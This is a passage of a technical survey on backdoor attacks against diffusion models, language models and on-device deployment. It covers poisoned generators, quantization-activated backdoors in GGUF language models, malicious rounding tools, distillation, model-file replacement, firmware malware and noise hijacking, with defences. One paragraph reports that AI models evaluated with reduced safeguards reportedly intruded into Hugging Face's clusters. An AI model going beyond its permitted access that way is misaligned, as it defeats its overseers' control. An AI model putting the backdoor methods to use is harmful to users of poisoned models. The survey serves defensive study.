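*Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier built for phones. Its attack, Eidolon, alters the denoiser and the text encoder, so it requires a malicious publisher. The trigger is a common misspelling, such as "ct" for "cat", or a word that appears mostly in captions for one class. When the classifier's developer asks for a cat and the prompt contains the trigger, the generator draws a dog with a noisy patch. The developer's software labels the picture as a cat, and the classifier learns to associate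 the patch with that label.

A developer could catch this by asking another model whether each picture matches its label. Al Nahian and colleagues therefore optimised the patch until CLIP mistook a dog with the patch for a cat, though a person would still see a dog. They then tested 180 of these pictures on BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, and 97% passed. Fewer than 1% passed when the patch was a fixed design.

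For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained classifiers on 4,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures. The backdoor worked 98.2% of the time on MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, and 98.5% on average across seven networks. MobileNetV2's accuracy on ordinary pictures rose from 79.7% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, the backdoor worked 95% of the time on pictures from the nine classes the attack had targeted and 82% across all 100 classes.

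These rates depend on how often the trigger appears in prompts. With another small network, ResNet-20, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time when 5% of prompts contained the trigger, 83.5% at 1% and 50.3% at 0.5%. The researchers chose these frequencies. They justify using misspellings as triggers by citing evidence that people make about three spelling mistakes per 100 words. But if one prompt in ten asks for a cat and people misspell "cat" 3% of the time, only 0.3% of prompts contain the misspelled word, which is below the lowest frequency tested. A developer who needs 10,000 pictures would probably use a script, which would avoid typing errors. The word-based trigger, which produced the MobileNetV2 result on CIFAR-10, is more plausible because a language model writing varied prompts could include the word by chance.

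In the TEMPO-Diffusion attack, Aiken and colleagues trained the denoiser to respond to a small pattern in the unfinished picture during a limited range of steps. The attack needs no special prompt or noise. The backdoor also activates on some runs with ordinary noise, so the generator spoils a fraction of the pictures in one class on its own. For traffic signs, that fraction ranged from 3% to 22% with DDPM. The spoiled pictures contained an 8-by-8-pixel magenta square, which the researchers chose because software could count it easily.

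The researchers trained classifiers on the generated pictures alone. In one version, the generator sometimes responded to requests for a chosen sign with a different sign bearing the square. The classifier then mistook signs with the square for the chosen one 98.5% of the time on a German collection and 86.9% on CALISA, a new collection of Canadian and US signs. At the measured rates, only about 62 of the 43,000 generated German signs would have had the square. In a clean-label version, where the square appeared only on the correct sign, the success rate fell to 28% on the German collection and 64% on CALISA.

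| Attack | Classifier | Test pictures | Generated pictures with the pattern | Labels correct? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-Chain Backdoor, from scratch, stripes | PreAct-ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | about 10% | yes | 99.6% |
| Data-Chain Backdoor, fine-tuned, stripes | ResNet-34 | ImageNet-10 | about 10% | yes | 63.7% |
| Eidolon, word trigger | MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | about 5% | no | 98.2% |
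| TEMPO-Diffusion, mixed signs | ResNet-50 | German signs | about 0.1% | no | 98.5% |
| TEMPO-Diffusion, clean-label | ResNet-50 | German signs | about 0.3% | yes | 28.4% |

The TEMPO-Diffusion results vary a lot with the sampler. When Aiken and colleagues tried to make the classifier confuse just two CALISA signs, the success rate was 100% with DDPM and 54% with DDIM, although DDIM had produced slightly more spoiled pictures. The confusion also spread to other signs, and they conclude that the attack isn't yet suitable for targeting a single pair.

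A developer could find many of these patterns by looking at the generated pictures. A magenta square or a dog labelled as a cat is obvious. Faint stripes on correctly labelled golf balls are the hardest to notice, but averaging all the pictures in a class would reveal a pattern that always appears in the same place. The developer can do this on their own computer in a single pass through the data, before the classifier is put on any device.

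### A cleaning model that protects the attacker

Some developers use diffusion models to defend classifiers against adversarial pictures, which contain a small change that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. The defender adds some noise to the picture, typically stopping at step 75 of 1,000, and then runs the denoiser. The noise drowns out the small change, and the denoiser restores the rest of the picture.

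*Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* shows how DIFF2 turns this defence against its user. The attacker first finds one pattern $r$ that makes a substitute classifier fail on many pictures. They then blend it into each training picture $x$:

$$x_r = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha r$$

An $\alpha$ of about 0.06 gave the best balance between success and visibility. The attacker trains the denoiser on both kinds of picture with this loss:

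$$L = \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert \varepsilon' - \varepsilon_\theta(x_{r,t},t)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ and $x_{r,t}$ are the two pictures with noise $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ added, and $\lambda$ weights the second term. The denoiser learns to treat $r$ as part of a normal picture, so it restores $r$ while still removing other adversarial changes. Because each term is the ordinary diffusion loss, the attack can also work through data alone. If someone adds blended pictures to a fine-tuning set, the developer's normal training supplies the second term.

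On CIFAR-10, the classifier misread 11.6% of triggered pictures after a clean diffusion model had processed them, and 81.7% after the backdoored one had. With the backdoored model, the classifier's accuracy barely changed on ordinary pictures, from 89.2% to 89.0%, and fell from 86.3% to 84.5% on pictures from a standard adversarial attack. The usual tests use these two kinds of picture, so a developer who ran them would conclude that the defence worked.

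The attacker doesn't need to know which classifier the developer uses, but knowing helps. A pattern designed on one ResNet worked about as well on several similar networks, but only 35% of the time on a vision transformer, which processes pictures differently. Designing the pattern on a transformer as well raised that rate to 57%.

A phone or camera could hardly run 75 denoiser steps for every picture, but DIFF2 still succeeded 88.9% of the time with a faster method that cleans the picture in one step. The size of the trigger is a bigger obstacle for an attacker. The pattern normally covers the whole picture, and shrinking it to a quarter of that area cut the success rate to about 10%. A printed sticker would therefore be a poor trigger for a home camera, but someone who uploads an image file to an app can alter every pixel.

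## Does shrinking a model for a device remove a backdoor or wake it?

Quantization does not reliably remove a backdoor. Most ordinary backdoors keep working when a model goes from 32 bits per weight to 8, and many survive at 4 bits. An attacker can also publish a model that behaves normally at full precision and turns harmful when somebody else rounds its weights. Researchers have demonstrated this attack on image classifiers and language models, but apparently no one has published a test on a diffusion model.

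### What rounding does to a weight

The simplest kind of 4-bit quantization divides the range of a layer's weights into equal steps of size $s$ and moves each weight $w$ to the nearest step:

$$\hat{w} = s\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{7}$$

If the largest weight in the layer is 0.7, the step is 0.1, and weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both round to 0.3. At 8 bits the divisor is 127 instead of 7, so the step shrinks to about 0.0055 and the two weights stay distinct, at 0.259 and 0.342.

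An attacker can therefore put a weight anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35 without changing the 4-bit model. Suppose a trigger switches on 100 inputs to one unit of the network, each with a strength of 1 and a weight of 0.26, and the unit responds only when their weighted total is above 28. At full precision the total is 26, so the unit does not respond. After rounding, each weight is 0.3, so the total is 30 and the unit responds. The attack works by making the rounding errors point the same way. In an ordinary network some weights round up and others round down, so the errors mostly cancel and the total would typically change by only about 0.3.

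### Ordinary backdoors usually survive

The evidence is mixed on whether 4-bit rounding removes backdoors that weren't designed with rounding in mind. Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, trained classifiers on data in which 20% of the pictures had a white square in the corner. At 8 bits, the backdoor still worked more than 96% of the time on all three networks and both datasets they report. They conclude that ordinary backdoors consistently survive rounding, but some of their 4-bit results contradict this. For a ResNet18 classifier trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, 4-bit rounding cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.4% to 4.2%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 55.8% to 45.2%.

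In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) found that the backdoor persisted more in a similar network with a similar trigger. At 4 bits, it worked 99.3% of the time on German traffic signs, with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it worked 91% of the time, even though the classifier's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 52.7%.

Two studies from November 2026 report different results for larger models. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports on backdoors made by editing the weights of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Quantization either left these backdoors intact or ruined the model. In one model, PaliGemma, the backdoor worked 96% of the time at 4 bits. At 8 bits it stopped working, but only 39% of the model's ordinary answers still matched those of an unedited copy. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the attacker's target never appeared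 after simulated 4-bit rounding. This is limited evidence that rounding removes backdoors, because only three of the six language models tested had produced the exact target before rounding, and the test did not establish that the rounded models were still useful.

### Backdoors that rounding switches on

Hong and colleagues also trained classifiers whose backdoor appears only after quantization. Their loss compares the full-precision model $f$ with rounded copies $f_b$, one for each number of bits $b$ that a victim might choose:

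$$L = \ell(f(x),y) + \lambda\sum_b\Big[\alpha\,\ell(f(x_t),y) + \beta\,\ell(f_b(x_t),y_t)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ measures classification error, $x$ is an ordinary picture with the correct label $y$, $x_t$ is a picture with the trigger, and $y_t$ is the attacker's label. The numbers $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. The first term keeps the model accurate. The second trains the full-precision model to ignore the trigger, and the third trains the rounded copies to obey it. After 50 passes through CIFAR-10, the results were:

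| Network | ASR at 32 bits | ASR at 8 bits | ASR at 4 bits | Accuracy at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% | 81.6% |
| ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% | 88.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% | 79.8% |

One in ten CIFAR-10 pictures belongs to the target class, so success rates of 9% and 11% at full precision probably indicate no backdoor effect. The 29% rate for VGG16 is high enough that a careful tester might notice it.

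The attack also worked through federated learning. Five of 100 participants sent malicious updates, and the backdoor's success rate in the quantized model rose from 20% to 81% over 350 rounds. At full precision the rate stayed below 20%, so testing only the full-precision model on the server would have given little warning.

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, attacked software that developers use to run models on phones, including TensorFlow Lite. This Google toolkit for small devices was on more than four billion mobile devices by 2020. The attack produces a classifier that ignores the trigger at full precision but responds to it once quantized. Training for both behaviors at once was unstable, so they first trained an ordinary backdoored classifier. They then retrained it to ignore the trigger, while limiting how far each weight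 could move so that the quantized version kept the backdoor.

They tested three networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. After conversion to 8 bits, the networks classified pictures containing the trigger as the attacker's chosen label nearly 100% of the time. Four well-known detection methods did not find the backdoor in the full-precision models. Google's team confirmed that adjusting TensorFlow Lite could not fix the problem, because it comes from rounding in general, not from a fault in that toolkit.

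### Files that strangers quantize

These early attacks assume that each weight rounds independently of its neighbours. GGUF, a file format popular for running language models on personal computers, often divides weights into blocks of 256 and smaller groups of 16 or 32, then searches for the scale and offset that give each group the smallest rounding error. Moving one weight can change the scale and so change how the others round. People also share image generators such as FLUX.1 in this format.

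Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap* (2025) that this complexity does not protect users. They quantize a malicious language model to find each weight's rounded value. Then they retrain the full-precision model to behave well, but keep each weight between its original value and its rounded one. For example, a weight of 0.26 that rounds to 0.30 must stay between those two numbers. They also freeze the weights that most affect the scales, which leaves about 75% to 82% free to move. Some weights may still round differently than before, but enough round the same way for the malicious behaviour to return when the model is quantized.

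The researchers tested three language models and nine GGUF settings. Quantization raised the rate of insecure code by up to 88.7 percentage points, the rate of answers containing the attacker's chosen content by up to 85.0 points, and the rate of refusals to harmless requests by up to 30.1 points. Quantization itself set off the behaviour, without a trigger word. A single uploaded model could target all nine settings. Volunteers commonly convert popular models to GGUF and upload the results, so a person who shares a harmful file may have done nothing wrong.

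An attacker may not need to publish a whole model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack on quantized language models in which the attacker ships only a LoRA adapter and doesn't need to know the victim's quantization settings.

### When the rounding tool is malicious

*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes QURA, an attack in which the original model is clean and the attacker tampers with the quantization software. A developer gives this software a trained model and a small set of unlabelled pictures, 512 in the CIFAR-10 tests. The software uses the pictures to measure typical values inside the network.

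The altered software first searches for a small patch that already pushes the model towards the attacker's label. It then rounds each weight up or down. With steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.26 can become 0.2 or 0.3. To choose, the software calculates which direction would strengthen the backdoor and which would preserve accuracy. If both are the same, it rounds that way. When they conflict, it rounds a few influential weights to strengthen the backdoor, usually 3% of the conflicting ones at 4 bits and 20% at 8 bits in image classifiers. It adjusts the rest to repair the damage to accuracy.

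| Model and data | ASR, 4 bits | Accuracy, normal tool → QURA | ASR, 8 bits | Accuracy, normal tool → QURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 91.6% → 91.4% | 35.1% | 92.1% → 88.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 78.5% | 53.0% → 53.4% | 95.3% | 53.4% → 20.5% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 100% | 64.1% → 63.2% | 83.6% | 65.4% → 65.0% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 99.99% | 96.4% → 97.3% | 99.2% | 97.5% → 97.2% |
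| BERT (text), movie-review sentences | 100% | 85.3% → 84.9% | 99.2% | 85.9% → 85.1% |

QURA is less reliable at 8 bits because the smaller rounding steps let the software change each weight less. On Tiny ImageNet, it achieved a high success rate with ResNet-18 only by ruining the classifier's accuracy, which any developer would notice. The two transformers, the vision model and BERT, were vulnerable at both precisions. This matters for image generators because their text encoders and many of their denoisers are transformers.

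The attack depends on searching for a good patch. On ResNet-18, a 6-by-6-pixel patch succeeded 87.8% of the time with the search and 3.3% without it, so an attacker can't use an arbitrary everyday object as the trigger and expect similar results.

Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the quantized weights with the originals. Ordinary rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, unless the weight lies outside the quantization range, so a weight of 0.26 that became 0.2 would stand out. But some legitimate tools also round certain weights to a value other than the nearest one to improve accuracy. A developer could get a clearer answer by running a trusted copy of the same tool on the same inputs and comparing the two files.

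### Reversing the attacker's rounding

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, propose a defence called QVec for models that turn harmful when an honest tool rounds them. It borrows from task arithmetic, in which researchers subtract one model's weights from another's and treat the difference as a skill that they can add or remove. Here the difference is the change caused by quantization, $\delta = Q(W) - W$, where $W$ is the full-precision model and $Q(W)$ the rounded one. The defender moves the weights the opposite way and quantizes again:

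$$\tilde{W} = Q(W - \alpha\delta)$$

For the weight of 0.26 that rounds to 0.3, $\delta$ is 0.04. If $\alpha$ is 1, the defender moves the weight to 0.22, which rounds to 0.2. A weight of 0.29 moves only to 0.28 and still rounds to 0.3. In general, a weight rounds to a different value when $(1+\alpha)|\delta|$ exceeds half a step. QVec therefore changes the rounded values of the weights with the largest rounding errors, which are likely to include those the attacker relied on most.

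QVec reduced the success rate of Hong and colleagues' attack on an 8-bit ResNet-18 from 98.2% to 0.14%, while accuracy fell from 90.2% to 88.8%. In the language model Gemma-2B, it reduced the share of answers containing the attacker's keyword from 92.9% to 0.07%. QVec did worse on MobileNetV2, the phone network. At 4 bits on CIFAR-10, the attack still worked 11% of the time, compared with 1.5% and 1.3% under EFRAP and LAC, two older defences that change the quantization process.

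These results may also overstate how well QVec works. Yang and colleagues say that it needs no triggered examples, but they choose the $\alpha$ with the lowest attack success rate among those that preserve accuracy. A real defender does not know the trigger, so they can't measure that rate. Choosing $\alpha$ by accuracy alone might leave more of the backdoor in place.

Random noise is a simpler option, but its results vary between studies. Ma and colleagues recommend adding a little noise to the weights before quantization. Hong and colleagues found that noise left their backdoor about 99% effective. In Yang and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, noise reduced that attack's success rate to 26% at 8 bits but left it at 97% at 4 bits. Against one attack on Gemma-2B, however, noise worked better than QVec. Another proposal, *ReQOR* (2026), repairs a quantized language model by using the full-precision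 version's behaviour as a reference.

Defences that compare a model before and after rounding need the full-precision weights, which a phone normally doesn't have. QVec also does not address conventional backdoors or malicious tools such as QURA.

### What might change in a diffusion model?

A classifier runs once per picture, but a diffusion model applies the same rounded denoiser at every step. If rounding pushes the unfinished picture in the same direction each time, a small effect could grow up to fourfold over four steps and 50-fold over 50. This could let an attacker hide a weaker change in the weights. But each step also re-estimates the picture and may remove a small push as if it were noise. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the trigger, the target and the number of steps.

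The attacker would also have to make the full-precision model behave well at every noise level, not just on one kind of input. BadDiffusion's loss already trains each noise level separately, so combining it with the loss from Hong and colleagues seems feasible but compute-intensive.

Such a backdoor is easier to hide in the text encoder. The encoder runs once per prompt, so repeated denoising doesn't complicate the attack, and in some phone generators it is a language model of the kind Egashira and colleagues attacked. If rounding changed the encoding of one phrase, a clean denoiser would generate whatever the new encoding described.

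Hong and colleagues found that retraining a whole classifier on a small set of clean data before quantization removed their quantization-activated backdoor. A large server model that a company prunes and distils for months would probably also lose such a backdoor. The danger is greater when someone downloads a finished checkpoint and quantizes it without further training.

### Does a few-step student inherit its teacher's backdoor?

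If none of the inputs that a developer uses for distillation contains the trigger, the student may never see the backdoor in action.

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ImageNet classifiers. Four ordinary backdoors worked between 96% and 100% of the time in the teachers but less than 1% of the time in students distilled on clean pictures. The researchers then built a backdoor that clean pictures could pass on. Their method, DAR, searches the training data for a pattern that already occurs naturally, such as a similar 4-by-4-pixel patch in the bottom right corner of many photographs. It changes the labels of the pictures with that pattern, about 5% of the total, but not the pictures themselves. Some of the clean photographs later used to train the student also contain the pattern, and the teacher gives the attacker's answer for those.

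The DAR backdoors worked 95% to 99% of the time in the student models. They also worked when the distillation pictures came from a different collection. They failed completely when the researchers left the target class out of a 50-class distillation set. The tests covered several image classifiers and CLIP, but no image generators.

Studies of other models also found that distillation can pass a backdoor from teacher to student. *INK* (2023) used natural image features to do this. For language models, *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that earlier backdoors mostly disappeared in distillation, while those with triggers likely to occur in the distillation data survived, so the attacker needed some idea of what that data would be. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) describes how a vision-language model can pass on a backdoor when a small number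 of distillation inputs contain the trigger, even though the developer never gives the student a malicious answer to copy.

A student model distilled from a clean teacher can also end up with a backdoor. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Qian Ma (2025) poisoned the distillation images rather than the teacher, using altered images that carried the trigger and that the clean teacher already mistook for the target class. The student learned to connect the trigger with that class.

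For diffusion models, the closest experiment is by Wang and Kantarcioglu (2024), in *How to Backdoor Consistency Models?*. A consistency model can turn noise into a finished picture in one step. They fine-tuned such models to produce a hat or a cat when the starting noise contained a box, a pair of glasses or a fixed sample of random noise. The backdoor worked even when it made up only 5% of the training. Picture quality fell as this share grew, with FID about 20% worse at 40%. This shows that a one-step generator can contain a backdoor, but they trained it in directly. There appears to be no published test of whether a few-step diffusion student inherits a backdoor from its teacher.

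The classifier results suggest that the type of trigger would matter most. A strong pattern in the starting noise would almost never occur by chance during distillation, so the student would have no examples to copy. A trigger phrase, however, can occur in ordinary captions. If a developer distilled a model on 15 million captions, a phrase found in one caption per million would give the student about 15 examples of the backdoor, and a phrase found in one per thousand would give it 15,000. Common triggers such as "high-quality" are therefore more likely to pass to a phone model than a nonsense word or a Cyrillic letter.

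There is also reason to expect more inheritance than in Lee and colleagues' tests of ordinary backdoors, because developers usually start a few-step student as a copy of its teacher. The copy has the backdoor in its weights before distillation begins. Training on clean prompts would have to erase it, and the distillation loss doesn't directly reward that. A text encoder that the developer reuses without retraining keeps any backdoor it had.

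Distillation can repair a poisoned model if the defender knows the trigger. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) describes a method in which a poisoned diffusion model acts as its own teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions and cross-attention, which helps confine the changes to the part of the picture that the trigger affects.

### Which file should a developer test?

These attacks give developers another reason to test the file that users will receive, because the full-precision model it was made from can be harmless or even completely clean. Pandey and Ye's results, however, seem to favor testing the full-precision model. They ran five detection methods on two backdoored classifiers and found the backdoor in two of ten tests at 32 bits, none at 8 bits and one at 4 bits. They recommend looking for backdoors before quantization, but also checking that each method works on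 the exact version that will ship.

The failure at 8 bits may have more to do with the software than with the backdoor. Both detections at 32 bits came from Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that an unusually small pattern can trigger. It finds that pattern by following gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output. At 8 bits it returned the same pattern size, 27.9, for every class, as if it had received no useful gradients. Chen and colleagues note that current tools don't directly support gradients for quantized models. Pandey and Ye also used a PyTorch function that normally leaves convolutional layers unquantized, so most of the network's weights probably hadn't changed.

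In their 4-bit test, they rounded the weights but stored the rounded values as ordinary 32-bit numbers, which allows gradients to pass through. Neural Cleanse again found the backdoor in the traffic-sign classifier but missed the one in the badly damaged CIFAR-10 classifier. A developer can likewise unpack a finished phone model's weights into ordinary numbers, without undoing the rounding, and run the detection tools on a workstation. This would preserve a backdoor that depends on rounded weights, but it could miss one that depends on how a particular chip rounds the values passed between layers, so the developer should also generate test pictures on the phone.

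## Can a model be altered after it has been released?

Testing a finished phone model is useful only if the phone keeps running the version the developer tested. An attacker can change a clean model after its release, or leave the weights alone and change the software or memory it depends on. The table lists the main places where this can happen, except for malicious quantization tools, which alter a clean model during compression.

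| Where the attacker acts | Access the attacker needs | Would a check of the stored weights reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model repository and loading software | a repository that the victim loads | only with a trusted copy for comparison |
| Model file on the device | an altered app that the victim installs, or deep control of the phone | yes |
| Firmware | a role in making or supplying the phone | not reliably, because malware can interfere with the check |
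| Random number generator | code running inside the image program | no |
| Memory | a program on the same machine and a map of its weak memory cells | no |

### Loading a model can run an attacker's code

Diffusers, a free Hugging Face software library that downloads and runs diffusion models, gets about seven million downloads a month. Some models come with their own code, so diffusers is supposed to ask for permission before it runs code from a repository. In July 2026, *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) described three flaws that let a malicious repository run code without that permission.

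All three flaws arose because diffusers checked for custom code at one stage of loading and ran it at a later one. In one, the check ignored a file with a particular name, but the loader ran it. The model still worked normally, so the user had no reason to suspect anything. Another flaw covered three related cases, including one in which diffusers skipped the check because the model was already on the user's disk. The attacker needed no special access to the victim's computer, only a repository or model folder that the victim would load.

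The remaining flaw was a gap of about 0.3 seconds between when Diffusers fetched a model's settings, which it then checked, and when it fetched the other files. Someone who controlled the repository could insert malicious code during that gap. Hitting one chosen person this way is almost impossible, but hitting any one of a popular model's many users is easier. If 10,000 people a day downloaded a model for the first time, at evenly spread times, the attacker would catch about one person for every 29 attempts. Anyone who started a download while the malicious version was online would see the usual warning, so repeated attempts could attract attention.

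Hugging Face released version 0.38.0, which fixed the flaws, nearly three months before Zaban and Shani published their report. They advise developers to request a specific version of a repository so that the files can't change halfway through a download. This doesn't help if the chosen version is already malicious.

Phone apps run converted models and don't normally include the diffusers library, so the more likely victim is a developer who loads a model on a workstation before compressing it. Malicious code there could change the weights or the app, and every user would receive the altered version. Zaban and Shani showed that such code could run, but they didn't show that anyone had used it to alter a model.

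An intruder at the company that hosts the models could alter them without exploiting a flaw in the loader. In July 2026, an intruder reached several of Hugging Face's internal computer clusters. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it had been evaluating with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had changed any public model.

### Replacing the file inside an app

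In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) tried to replace the models in 116 Android apps from Google Play with backdoored versions. They succeeded with 54 apps, which continued to run normally. One was a payment app with more than 100 million downloads.

DeepPayload doesn't retrain the original model or need its training data. It adds a small network that looks for a trigger object in the camera's picture, then combines two possible outputs:

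$$y = m\,a + (1-m)\,b$$

Here $a$ is the attacker's output and $b$ is the original model's. The number $m$ is 1 when the small network finds the trigger and 0 otherwise, so the formula works like an "if" statement. The network found 89.3% of simple-shaped triggers in photographs from 30 volunteers, and 97.4% of its detections were correct. Adding the backdoor slowed the models by less than two milliseconds and reduced their accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

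Of the 62 failures, 34 occurred because the apps detected that someone had repackaged them. Most of the others occurred because the researchers' software did not support certain file formats or inputs, a limitation an attacker could probably fix. Li and colleagues also submitted the 54 altered apps to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs. It reported no problems, because such programs mostly look for malicious code.

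The attacker still has to get the altered app onto the victim's phone. Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead intercept a model while an app downloads it, or use a malicious app to change models in storage that several apps share. JuZhou's Android app keeps its model files in a private folder, which should prevent other apps from changing them on an uncompromised phone.

The same method could work on an image generator, although there appears to be no published test. The attacker could store a finished picture in the model file for the generator to output. An uncompressed colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes about three megabytes, or 0.1% of the size of the iPhone version of DreamLite. A developer could find the extra branch by comparing the model's structure with the original design, which is easier than finding a backdoor spread across millions of weights.

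Attackers can easily study the models in many apps. Sun, Sun and colleagues found in *Mind Your Weight(s)* that 41% of machine-learning apps did not protect their models at all, and that 66% of the models in the apps that did could still be extracted, according to *NeuroDeX* (2025). These figures measure how easily someone can copy a model, not replace it. An app with a readable model can still check the file and refuse to load an altered one.

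Protection against altered models can depend on when a device checks their weights. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple devices and firmware and found readable weights in 368. They then changed 16 bytes in a model that decides whether to group events or show the most recent one. This switched the model's answer on seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the eighth. They found no check of the weights when the system loaded the model.

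The change affected almost every input and needed no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. The weight file was only 208 bytes long, so the result is weak evidence of how many bytes an attacker would need to change in an image generator. The researchers loaded the altered model themselves and did not observe an Apple service acting on its answers.

The attack also required far more access than an ordinary app has. iOS keeps its system models in a sealed part of storage and verifies the seal at startup. To change the file, Agyemang and colleagues jailbroke a virtual iPhone, which removed Apple's restrictions. Restarting the device restored the original model. An attacker who controlled the startup process could make the change permanent.

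Models that a device downloads later are stored outside the sealed area. An attacker with full administrator rights could therefore change them without breaking the seal, although the researchers' experiments targeted models inside the sealed area. Their collection also includes three models that a device can retrain on its own. A check that compares these models with a fixed original would reject legitimate updates as well as malicious ones.

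### When the phone is compromised before sale

Firmware is the software that a manufacturer installs on a device before selling it. In October 2026, the security company Bitdefender reported malware, which it named Midnight Mimosa, in the firmware of cheap Android phones. The company observed it on thousands of devices in more than 150 countries over about two years, according to *Thousands of cheap Android phones shipped with ad-fraud malware* (Antoniuk, 2026). *Some cheap Android phones are shipping with malware baked in* (Oberoi, 2026) names Doogee and Cubot among the affected brands.

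The malware makes money from fake ad views and clicks, and neither report describes it as targeting AI models. But it can install and remove apps, grant them permissions, and run new code without the owner's approval. An attacker could use this control to replace an image app or its model.

To plant such malware, an attacker needs access to the phone or its firmware before sale. Bitdefender has not established who planted the malware or at what point in the supply chain. One phone it examined cost about $180. Many phones in that price range are probably too slow to generate images comfortably, which limits the immediate risk to on-device diffusion models.

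An app can't always verify its own model. Sophos' *Android devices ship with firmware level malware* describes Keenadu, malware hidden in a system library that every Android app uses, so each app on an infected phone runs with a copy of Keenadu in its own memory. If an app compared its model with a known original, Keenadu's operators could change the result or alter the weights afterwards. They would also have easier options than backdooring the model, as would anyone who can rewrite an app.

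### Changing the noise but not the model

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and replaces the function that supplies its random numbers. The attacker needs to run code inside the image program. A developer could let that code in by installing a malicious software package with a name similar to a genuine one.

In its simplest form, the attack uses DDIM's lack of fresh noise, which makes the final picture $x_0$ depend only on the weights $\theta$, the starting noise $z$ and the prompt $c$:

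$$x_0 = f_\theta(z,c)$$

The same starting noise and prompt produce the same first prediction. Subtracting that prediction gives the same slightly cleaner picture, and every later step repeats in the same way. An attacker who expects a certain prompt can therefore try different starting noises on a public copy of the model and choose one that produces a picture they want. The replacement function then supplies that noise every time. If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, the attacker also fixes the seed so that the added noise repeats.

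You et al. tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and SDXL, using a workstation with an RTX 3090 graphics card. They measured similarity with SSIM, which compares the structure of two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical. With a known prompt, the score was 1.00 in all 100 trials for each model. It was also 1.00 when they used a sampler with fresh noise on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

These perfect scores follow from the arithmetic. They show that an attacker can make the program repeat a picture, but the picture must be one that the clean model could generate from the user's prompt. In the researchers' example, a prompt for a cat on a windowsill produced the same image of one three times.

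They also report that 98% to 100% of pictures with an obscene target passed Stable Diffusion's safety checker. This could mean that the checker missed obscene pictures or that many of the pictures weren't obscene. Their other measurement doesn't settle the question, because they give the distance between the prompt and the picture as 2.2 to 2.6 and call it a cosine distance, which can't exceed 2.

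Control was much weaker when the attacker did not know the prompt. At the guidance setting used in the main tests, which makes the model follow the prompt closely, fixed noise gave a similarity of 0.222, compared with 0.109 for fresh noise. At a lower setting, where the prompt has less influence, the scores were 0.279 and 0.066. For comparison, ordinary pictures of the same prompt scored about 0.18 in the main test. The fixed noise may have influenced the composition, but the prompt still determined most of the picture. The abstract's claim that the attack works independently of the prompt is too strong.

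The known-prompt attack would suit an app with a fixed menu of prompts, like DreamLite's phone version, because the attacker could try every option in advance. If the denoiser also had a backdoor, the replacement function could instead supply the noise that triggers it.

Under this attack, a user who entered the same prompt twice would get the same picture twice, and the comparison of starting noises described earlier would expose the repetition. The attack is therefore detectable, although You et al. call it inherently undetectable. Checking the weights would not reveal it, and the chosen noise can have a normal variance and histogram. An attacker could make the repetition harder to notice by substituting the chosen noise only occasionally.

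### Would a quantum random number generator help?

As a defence, You and colleagues took unpredictable random numbers from a hardware device that measures quantum events. With these numbers, similarity fell to the level of ordinary pictures. The team also proved that the device has zero probability of producing the attacker's chosen noise, or a negligible probability once a computer has rounded the numbers.

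The proof covers the device but not the software between the device and the denoiser. An attacker who can replace the usual random number function may also be able to replace the code that reads the quantum numbers, converts them to a bell curve or passes them to the model. In the experiments, the program loaded quantum numbers from a file prepared in advance, so altering that file would also have been enough.

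The defence worked because it bypassed the compromised function. Numbers from the operating system's random source would probably have had the same effect, and You and colleagues acknowledge that such sources resist both versions of their attack. That option is more practical for a phone, which has no slot for the expansion card they used. As they describe it, the defence replaces only the starting noise, so a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step could still receive those later numbers from the attacker.

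The closest evidence from phones concerns the code that prepares data for a model. *Beyond the Model* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studied 320 Android apps that used ML Kit, Google's toolkit for machine learning on phones. The researchers could attack 81.56% of the apps through their data-preparation code without stopping them from working. The study predates the phone image generators described earlier, but it shows that protecting a model's weights does not protect everything that affects its output.

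### Flipping bits in memory

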